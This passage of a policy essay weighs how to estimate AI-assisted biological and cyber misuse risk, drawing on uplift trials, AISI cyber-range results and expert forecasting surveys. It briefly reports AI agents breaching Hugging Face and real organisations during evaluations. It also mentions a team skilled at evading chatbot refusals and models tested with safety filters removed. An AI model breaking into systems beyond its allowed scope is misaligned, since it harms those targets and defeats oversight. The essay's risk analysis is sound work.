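The second and third analysts would both adopt the safeguard, though their estimates, 0.02% and 2%, differ by a factor of 100. The first analyst's estimate of 0.005% is only a factor of four below the second's, but that analyst would not adopt it. If the official has money for one more study, it should look for evidence that could separate 0.005% from 0.02%, because that difference affects the decision.

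Other disagreements may matter more than the one about probability. If the safeguard reduces the risk by only 5% instead of half, the break-even probability rises to 0.1%, and the second analyst should oppose it. The decision to adopt the safeguard might therefore depend on whether analysts think attackers could switch to another company's model.

The hundredfold difference between the analysts' estimates matters again when a stronger measure is available. Suppose a ban on the model would cost $100 billion a year and remove all of the added risk. It would cost $99 billion more than the safeguard and remove the other half of the risk, so the extra expense is justified only if the added probability is above 0.99%. The analyst who estimates 2% should support the ban, and the one who estimates 0.02% should support only the safeguard. The difference also matters when the budget is limited. At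 0.02%, the safeguard avoids $2 of expected loss for every dollar spent, so a health programme that avoids $10 per dollar should come first.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Fixing known flaws in hospitals' software passes this test because it also protects hospitals from gangs that don't use AI. The $1 billion safeguard fails unless it has some other benefit. A reader of the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. This is a fair challenge, since a policy that does some good when the risk is negligible may be far too weak when it is not.

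An official who can't rank the estimates might compare the worst mistake each choice could lead to. Adopting the safeguard wastes $0.5 billion a year if the lowest estimate in the table is right, while rejecting it forgoes $199 billion if the highest is. This comparison favours the safeguard, but it gives great influence to whoever supplies the most extreme estimate. Raising the imagined loss to $200 trillion would cut the break-even probability to 0.001%, and a large enough loss would justify almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Extreme estimates therefore need supporting evidence before analysts include them in the range.

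Belief and plausibility can sometimes settle whether to adopt the safeguard. Lohn warns that they aren't always lower and upper bounds on the probability, especially when sources conflict. When they are, the official should adopt the safeguard if belief is above the break-even point of 0.01% and reject it if plausibility is below that point. With catastrophic misuse, the evidence for an attack may be negligible and the evidence against it incomplete. The break-even point then lies between belief and plausibility, and she still has to decide how cautious to be.

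### Does every choice imply a probability?

Defenders of probability reply that any decision about the safeguard implies a probability estimate. An official who rejects the safeguard acts as if the added risk is below 0.01% a year, and one who adopts it acts as if the risk is higher. They argue that officials should state the estimate so that others can criticise it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a forum post by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI, and that they complement scenario planning.

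Probabilities can also expose inconsistent decisions. Suppose the official rejects the $1 billion safeguard but approves a $10 billion one that also halves the risk. The second is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.1%, so no single estimate can justify both decisions.

However, a choice reveals much less than a probability does. If the official adopts the safeguard, that implies only that she thinks the risk is above 0.01%, which is as consistent with 0.02% as with 20%. Even that follows only if she is comparing expected costs and benefits. She might adopt the safeguard because the law requires it, or because she can withdraw it later if it proves unnecessary. She can also notice that her two decisions conflict by comparing their break-even points, without estimating the risk herself. And she can defend "above 1 in 10,000" more easily than "3%" to the people who bear the cost.

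This answer works best for a single decision. Suppose the official approves a measure that is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.1%, and rejects another that would be worthwhile at 0.2%. If expected cost is her only reason for both choices, she is acting on an estimate between those two figures, and people who bear the cost can reasonably ask where that estimate came from.

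## Do test results show what real attackers could do?

An official can calculate a safeguard's break-even probability, but to compare it with the real risk, she has to know how much a model would help an attacker. Developers can give her the model's test scores. Some researchers think that a model that answers laboratory questions better than a virologist will let non-virologists do some of a virologist's work. Others think the scores reveal little about attacks, because most people who try to make biological weapons fail for lack of practical skill or a working laboratory, and a chatbot can't supply either.

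An uplift trial can test these claims by comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools. In biology, the task has to be a harmless substitute for the real one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), rules often prohibit testing that involves biological weapons, and much of the evidence about attackers and the technical difficulties they face is confidential. Researchers therefore argue more about how closely the substitute resembles an attack than about the trials' results.

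### Attack plans on paper

The first trials required only written work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from the US research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave 12 teams of three researchers seven weeks to plan a biological attack while playing the part of groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

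Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. But a trial with 12 teams could easily miss a real benefit. The published figures imply a 95% range for the chatbots' effect from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its tools. Two extra teams had a chatbot and operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots, and their plans ranked worst and third-worst of the 15. Another extra team, skilled at getting round chatbots' refusals, produced the best plan, which scored 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute this to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature rather than to the chatbot. They also warn that the specialists did not discuss this plan as a group, a step that lowered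 the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even without that reduction, 5.24 is well below the average of 7 that Righetti assumed in his imagined trial.

One of the chatbots refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. The trial therefore tested the chatbot together with its safeguards, which is right for a product that a company runs on its own servers. The results may understate how much an open-weight model could help once someone has removed its refusals.

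OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and everyone answered written questions on five stages of making and using a biological weapon. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI gave only the biologists a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain could come from the version rather than their expertise.

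Critics disputed the statistics. Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the gain would have been significant without a correction OpenAI applied to its test. Researchers use such corrections to reduce false alarms when they make many comparisons, because some will look significant by chance. But the correction also makes a real effect easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake when the subject is mass-casualty weapons. Walsh also objected to the scoring. A participant who left out an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew nearly everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

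Nobody in either trial tried to make anything. That limits what the negative results mean, and it would have limited a positive result just as much, because a person can write a good plan and be unable to carry it out.

### Expert answers and hands-on skill

By 2025 the best models were outscoring specialists on written tests. The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published that April. Its questions, many with images, are about problems that arise in virology laboratories. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The questions were meant to cover tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn on the job and seldom write down. Biosecurity specialists have long counted on the need for this knowledge as a barrier to amateurs.

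Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than most people think. They draw on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and on earlier scientists' efforts to document how to produce viruses, to list what a person needs to complete a technical project. They argue that a language model can put those things into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about making live poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon, and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

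This is a strong argument against assuming that words cannot convey laboratory skill, but it is weaker evidence of how much models help. Brent and McKelvey know the subject and could tell which answers were right and what to ask next, which a novice may not be able to do. The bomb-maker's case shows that one determined person succeeded without AI, but to estimate risk, an analyst also needs to know how many similar people tried and failed.

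*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made the opposing case a year earlier, before the models that beat the virologists. It describes the steps from a harmful intention to an idea, a genetic sequence and finally a living agent, which the attacker must then test and release. Information helps mainly with the early steps. An attacker still needs materials, specialist training and a well-equipped laboratory, and the paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. Righetti's later simulation put the number at 89,000. The paper found no study that had connected better information to success in the later steps.

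They also found that no trial with an internet-only comparison had shown a significant increase in risk. But these were the small written trials just described, plus a brief report from Anthropic of "minor uplift" without full details of its methods. Peppin and colleagues were right that the published evidence did not establish a danger, though it could not establish safety either. They limited their conclusion to the models of the time. Stephen Casper, one of the group, later co-wrote the Harvard pre-mortem.

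### The Active Site trial

Resolving the dispute required testing novices in a laboratory. Earlier public studies of this kind were short or had no more than ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The study's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up. The team registered its main question in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

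The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After four hours of training in using language models, they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

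The table gives the results as head counts, along with the numbers the team had expected when it planned the trial.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Expected to complete all three core tasks | 31 (40.4%) | 14 (18.8%) |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

If two more people with language models had succeeded, their group would have done better than the other group. So the result is no evidence that the models made people less likely to succeed. The useful question is how large a benefit we can rule out from nine successes among 153 people.

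The results can exclude a large gain in percentage points. A standard calculation from the head counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect of about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The 22-point gain that the team planned for is far outside that range. Righetti, a senior author of this study, had imagined a trial with a 10-point gain for his risk model, and that gain is also narrowly outside the range. The comparison is loose because his trial would have lasted longer and used graduates.

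The trial's results do not rule out a large relative increase in success from using language models. The group with language models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the internet group, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. Given five successes in the internet group, the language-model group would have needed 13 to pass the trial's test of significance. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The relative increase is what matters for a risk model, because a rise of only five percentage points, from 5 successes in 100 to 10, doubles the number of capable people.

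Because the core result was so uncertain, the team also pooled the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. The team estimated that language models make a person 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical similar task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The simple comparison has the same upper end by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Both estimates are above 1, even though fewer people finished the core tasks with language models than without them, because the model also uses results from tasks that more people completed. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis registered in advance. The estimate is best read as a modest benefit that might be zero.

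In Righetti's model, if laboratory success rose by a factor of 1.32 for everybody and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would increase from 0.15% to about 0.20%. The interval around 1.32 gives a range of 0.10% to 0.35%. His imagined trial led to a yearly chance of 1.0%.

Other measures also favoured the group with language models. That group completed the cell task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 completed it with language models and 40 of 64 without. The difference is significant, but the team made several comparisons without correcting for their number. The team also tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models reached the step. This difference in progress may matter for the determined few who persist for a year in Righetti's model, since the trial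 stopped after eight weeks.

### Where the help fell short

The results only partly fit the obvious explanation, which is that the models had the answers but the novices lacked the manual skill to use them. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells look healthy. Specialists had expected novices to struggle with it, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. That supports Brent and McKelvey's claim that people overrate tacit knowledge.

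Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, a task that depends more on written information. Participants with language models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. A virologist might have spotted the mistakes. The participants failed partly because of the models' answers and partly because they couldn't check them, and neither problem shows up when a model answers questions an expert has written in technical language.

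Between the second week and the eighth, participants with language models came to think the models less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, above any single language model. Four in ten of those with language models never uploaded a picture to one. Heavier users did not do better at the cell task, so low use alone does not explain the models' limited effect.

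The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. But an attacker might spend longer learning to use a model, work in a team, or add specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

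The models are also out of date. The newest ones in the trial came out in August 2025, late in the study, and no public laboratory trial seems to have repeated the test with models released in 2026. If newer models make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, they may have removed one of the main obstacles. The trial is evidence that, in the summer of 2025, models with high scores on virology questions did not turn most novices into competent virologists. Officials can't use it to conclude that a model released a year later is safe, or to judge how much a model would help someone with a biology degree and several years in a laboratory.

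### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Hacking tests come much closer to the real task. A simulated company network can run the same software as a real one, and a model can carry out the attack itself, so success doesn't depend on whether a novice understands its advice.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking puzzles and on larger simulations called cyber ranges. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests one skill, and an intruder has to combine many, so AISI built a range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

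*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range. The model has to steal data from a protected database by exploring the network, taking passwords and moving between machines. It has a standard set of hacking tools and can process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can see how far a failed attempt got.

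The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

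With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. The small number of attempts matters less here than in the Active Site trial, because AISI wanted to know whether a model can complete the attack at all. One success shows that it can under the conditions of the test.

Those conditions are easy for the attacker. AISI describes the networks as small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. The lack of defenders also changes the meaning of a success rate. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts:

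1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

A failed attempt in the simulation only uses computing time, but in a real company it may set off an alarm, leading security staff to change the passwords and making further attempts much harder. An alarm matters less to a gang that can move on to another victim, so repeated attempts are a greater danger to small companies as a group than to any one well-guarded bank.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but much weaker evidence against the scores, because capability alone does not produce an attack. The same scores would also be consistent with a rise in ordinary break-ins, which would take longer to show up in the statistics.

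Models have also broken into systems that nobody built for a test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, as the testing organisation METR described in August, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These incidents are strong evidence that the models can succeed against real targets. But they do not show how much AI would help a criminal gang, which would have to use a model with its safeguards on, or an open-weight model.

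### Trials that could settle the question

In biology, the simplest improvement is a larger trial. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, making the whole trial more than four times the size of Active Site's. To detect a 1.4-fold rise, they would need about 1,800 in each group. Few organisations could train, supervise and equip so many novices, and the models would be obsolete before the results came out.

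Choosing tasks that more people complete would be cheaper. If a third or half of the participants without a model can finish, a trial of moderate size can detect a modest benefit. Researchers could also run trials for longer than eight weeks and record each step, as Hong and colleagues did, so that people who nearly finish still provide evidence. But an easier task may leave out the obstacle that stops real attackers. Peppin and colleagues want assessments to cover the whole chain, and a trial could cover more of it by having participants set up a laboratory, order harmless materials from suppliers and combine the tasks into one project.

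A trial could also test whether benchmark scores predict success in the laboratory. Researchers would give some participants a model with a low score on the Virology Capabilities Test, others a model with a high score, and the rest only the internet. If success rose with the score, an official could put some trust in the next model's scores without waiting for another trial. If it did not, developers would have little reason to use the test in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The trial should include people with different amounts of training. Experienced biologists may gain more than novices because they are better at catching a model's mistakes, or less because they need less help.

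Whatever the design, the researchers should decide beforehand how big a gain would matter. After its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI said it didn't know whether the increases it saw mattered in practice. One way to decide is to use Righetti's model, which works back from a number of expected deaths to the laboratory success rate that would produce it.

Tests of AI hacking lack a comparison between people with and without a model. Researchers could recruit teams with little, moderate and expert skill, give a model to half the teams at each level, and have them all attack copies of the same network from outside while a security team tries to stop them. Researchers could then measure uplift by comparing how often each team got in, how long it took and whether the defenders noticed. A group with ordinary hacking software would provide the baseline that AISI's ranges lack.

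Researchers could then go further than biologists can, and have models attack real organisations that have given permission. Companies already hire people to test their defences this way. If models that do well on the ranges also do well against these organisations, the ranges are a reasonable guide to real attacks. But organisations that volunteer probably have better security than most, so researchers would need to include some of the small firms and hospitals that criminals prefer.

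## Why experts disagree, and how accurate their estimates have been

Officials often have to decide about a model long before anyone can run a good trial, so they ask experts what the test scores mean for the real risk. The answers differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it is that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 will kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, April 2026) reports a median answer of 0.3%. A quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower, and another quarter were 1% or higher.

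Even the middle half of the answers therefore spans a factor of 200. Such an outbreak would happen about once in 20,000 years at 0.005% a year, and about once a century at 1%. If it killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 5 deaths a year at the low end and 1,000 at the high end.

Part of the disagreement may be about what the question covers. FRI counted accidental leaks from laboratories as well as deliberate releases. Someone who worries about accidental leaks could answer 1% while thinking that terrorists add almost nothing to the risk, and that 1% would not be an estimate of misuse.

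### How researchers collect expert estimates

A Delphi study is the most common way to question a panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a large one, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they had relevant knowledge of. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could give reasons. In October, the organisers showed the experts charts of the ratings, along with the anonymous reasons, and let them revise their answers. The organisers repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

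Anonymity makes it harder for the panel to defer to its most famous member, and reading other people's reasons helps experts notice when they have misunderstood a question. But an expert who sees that most of the panel gave a lower number may follow the majority without learning anything, and the organisers can't easily tell this from a genuine change of mind. The MIT-led study may also have discouraged experts from revising their estimates, because its organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance and it was easiest to leave them unchanged.

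Most panels are far smaller. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, a biosecurity Delphi study in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, gives 8 to 20 people as a suitable size, and SaferAI's ransomware panel had nine. The biosecurity study recruited some panelists through referrals because people often drop out of Delphi studies. Referrals are practical, but experts may tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

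*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 170 superforecasters and subject experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and then could submit new ones. The paper calls the results the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but acknowledges that the two groups disagreed substantially. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters generally gave lower estimates than biorisk experts did. The exception was catastrophe from a natural pathogen, for which the median estimate was 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among experts.

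Unlike these procedures, a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke gives more weight to the people who are usually right. The organisers first write test questions whose answers they know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

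The organisers then count where the true answers fall. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about nine true answers between the low and high figures, split evenly around the middle figure. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose one true answer falls below an expert's low figure, four fall between her low and middle figures, and five fall between her middle and high figures. Her score is about 0.68. If a more confident colleague gives narrower ranges, and three true answers fall below them, four inside and three above, his score is about 0.002.

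Finally, the organisers multiply each calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and use the product as the expert's weight. Without the second score, an expert could do well by answering "between 0 and 100%" every time. The narrow-range score usually varies much less between experts than the calibration score, so the overconfident colleague's poor calibration would leave him with almost no influence on the combined estimate. Many versions of the method would exclude him.

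Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the question analysts want answered. Engineers can test experts on past equipment failures before asking about future ones. Analysts have no record of past AI-assisted epidemics, so they can only use related questions, such as how often novices succeed in a laboratory.

Parry and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They scored their respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes and picked out the best 15, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate for the 2028 outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. But the middle half of its answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. Using only the most accurate forecasters' estimates would have lowered the median a little and left most of the disagreement in place.

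### How the averaging rule changes the answer

Suppose four experts estimate the yearly chance of an attack at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. An analyst who wants one number can add the estimates and divide by four, which gives the mean. She can take the midpoint of the two middle estimates, which gives the median. Or she can multiply all four and take the fourth root, which gives the geometric mean:

(0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 10)^(1/4) = 0.32, or 0.32%

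The table shows the three results, and what happens when one expert changes his or her mind.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.32% |
| Highest estimate rises to 20% | 5.3% | 0.55% | 0.38% |
| Lowest estimate falls to 0.0001% | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.10% |

The mean is nearly nine times the geometric mean, although both are calculated from the same expert opinions. In the earlier example, a ban on a model was worth its extra cost only if the added risk was above 0.99% a year. Of the three averages, only the mean is high enough to justify that ban.

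There is a good argument for using the mean. If an official thinks that exactly one of the four experts is right, and that each is equally likely to be, then the official's estimate of the chance of an attack should be the mean, 2.8%. Most of that figure comes from the most worried expert's estimate. This sensitivity to high estimates is also the mean's weakness, because one careless answer of 50% would outweigh all the others.

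The geometric mean is suited to cases where all four experts are estimating the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors tend to cancel when the analyst multiplies their estimates. But very low answers can pull the result down, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median is the safest choice if some respondents have misread the question. But it also gives little weight to an expert whose answer is extreme because she knows something the others don't.

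An average can also describe a position that nobody holds. In 2023, FRI brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the sceptics' first estimates had a median of 0.1% and a mean of 0.54%, while the concerned group's had a median of 25% and a mean of 28.4%. Across all 22 estimates, the median was 3.5% and the mean was about 14.5%. An official who heard only "3.5%" would take it for the panel's central view, but no sceptic gave more than 3% and nobody in the concerned group gave less than 4%.

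### Two forecasts that researchers could check

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on the accuracy of extreme-risk forecasts is slow. But researchers can check forecasts about tests and trials within months.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The institute then asked how that risk would change if AI reached various milestones, such as matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the median estimate rose to 1.5%.

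Most participants thought AI would not reach that milestone until after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the test, reports that o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. AI had probably also reached another milestone, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

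The second check came from the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory. The 77 people in FRI's later survey predicted, before they knew the results, what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

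Bad luck could explain the error about the internet group, but not the error about language models. If the internet group's true success rate had been 12%, there was a 9% chance that five or fewer of its 76 members would succeed. If the true rate with language models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people was less than one in a million. The researchers who ran the trial guessed no better, having planned for 40%.

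Virologists made the least accurate estimates, even though they know the laboratory work best. Yet their median estimates with and without language models imply that the models would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' main mistake was to overrate beginners, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how long it took them to learn it.

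This does not show that superforecasters are better judges of biological risk than virologists. Parry and colleagues found that the differences between the groups were not statistically significant by the usual standard, though the ranking held in more than three-quarters of the samples they simulated from their data. Everyone was also predicting the same trial, so if its tasks were harder than they sounded, everyone who took the description at face value would have made the same mistake.

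### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Forecasters in the first study underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The panels were different, so the same people didn't necessarily make both mistakes. But both could come from the belief that an AI system able to beat virologists on a written test would transform what amateurs can do in a laboratory. Anyone who believes this will think such a system is far off, and will expect it to help amateurs a great deal once it exists.

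The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with limited bioscience training on computer-based biology tasks, and found that language models let them perform at or above the level of experts. The models seem to help a great deal with work done on a computer, but the forecasters apparently expected much more of that help to carry over to the laboratory than actually did in 2025.

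Timing may also have contributed. FRI learned of the trial in August 2025, four months after o3's virology score became known. Respondents who had just seen AI beat predictions by years had good reason to guess high.

Officials can't correct expert estimates with a single rule, such as halving them all. A risk model like Righetti's needs estimates of both what AI can do and what people achieve with its help. If experts underestimate the first and overestimate the second, the errors partly cancel, and nobody knows which error is larger.

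The two studies also allow a rough check of consistency. The first panel put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test. After AI did so, the later panel gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, the same as the first panel's figure without the milestone. The later respondents, who included more superforecasters, may have thought that the test mattered less. The original question may also have led people to assume too much, because someone who expected the milestone after 2030 but had to imagine it by early 2026 would probably have imagined faster progress in everything else too. Officials should therefore be careful with any estimate of the form "the risk will rise to 1.5% if AI passes this test".

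Estimates of what safeguards can do have the same weakness, since they also depend on imagined conditions. FRI's first panel thought the yearly risk would be 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make live influenza virus. The panel thought this would fall to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk, if AI companies made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. No one has tested the estimate, but officials can use it to see which measures specialists would look at first.

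### What happened when forecasters saw the result

Three months after the second survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. By then they knew the trial's result and had seen one another's forecasts. Thirty left their estimate of the 2028 outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together.

It isn't clear why the forecasts converged. The trial's result gave respondents new evidence, which could have helped those who had disagreed about novices' skill agree on a number. Seeing the other forecasts could have had the same effect without any new evidence, as in a Delphi study. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show some respondents only the result and others only the forecasts. It is also unclear whether the narrower range is more accurate, because nobody yet knows the true risk.

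The respondents also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median prediction for the group with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the predictions for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. That range is narrow given that chance alone commonly moves the result by about three percentage points in a group of 77 people, so the forecasters were relying very heavily on a small trial of old models. They may have gone from overestimating AI to underestimating it, which repeating the trial would test.

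FRI also asked how a better result for AI would change the estimated risk. If a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with models, it would rise to 1.3%. In the first case, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would slightly more than double the risk, presumably because attackers face other obstacles and few people want to attack. Similarly, in Righetti's model, the yearly risk triples when the graduates' laboratory success rises elevenfold and nothing else changes.

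### Why surveys give such different figures

Earlier surveys produced much higher estimates for biological attacks. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of national security experts, who on average put the chance of a biological attack somewhere in the world within ten years at about one in three. In 2015 Boddie and colleagues reported in *Science* on a Delphi study in which about 60 specialists estimated the chance of a large-scale attack within a decade. The answers covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent, with an average somewhat above 50 percent.

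It's hard to show that these figures were wrong, though they look alarmist beside FRI's 0.3%. The count of bioterrorism incidents mentioned earlier, which ends in 2014, includes no deaths after the 2001 anthrax letters. But an event with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen, so this is only weak evidence against Lugar's experts. How their estimate compares with the record also depends heavily on how large an attack has to be to count. One lethal incident in 43 years implies about a 21% chance of another in any ten years, which isn't far below their estimate. The chance of an attack that kills thousands must be much lower.

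In December 2008, a US government commission made the bolder prediction that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* says that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this, and that the prediction may have fed the suspicion that people exaggerate the biological threat. Whether it came true again depends partly on which attacks count, since chemical attacks are fairly common and most do little harm.

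The median estimate among participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophe in Oxford was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would wipe out humanity by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses these estimates as a starting point but considers them highly subjective. The organisers had not checked the respondents' calibration, and people who attend such a conference may be more worried than other experts.

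The MIT-led study of 2026 reports the highest estimate of the recent surveys. Its experts gave a 21.0% chance that weapons and cyberattacks involving AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. Spread evenly, that is about 4.6% a year, roughly 15 times FRI's 0.3%. Most of that gap could exist without any disagreement about epidemics.

| | FRI (2026) | MIT-led study (2026) |
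|---|---|---|
| Danger | Human-caused disease outbreak | Any AI-assisted cyberattack or weapon |
| Smallest harm that counts | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or severe damage to society |
| Period | The year 2028 | Five years from late 2025 |
| Average | Median | Mean |
| Answer | 0.3% | 21.0% |

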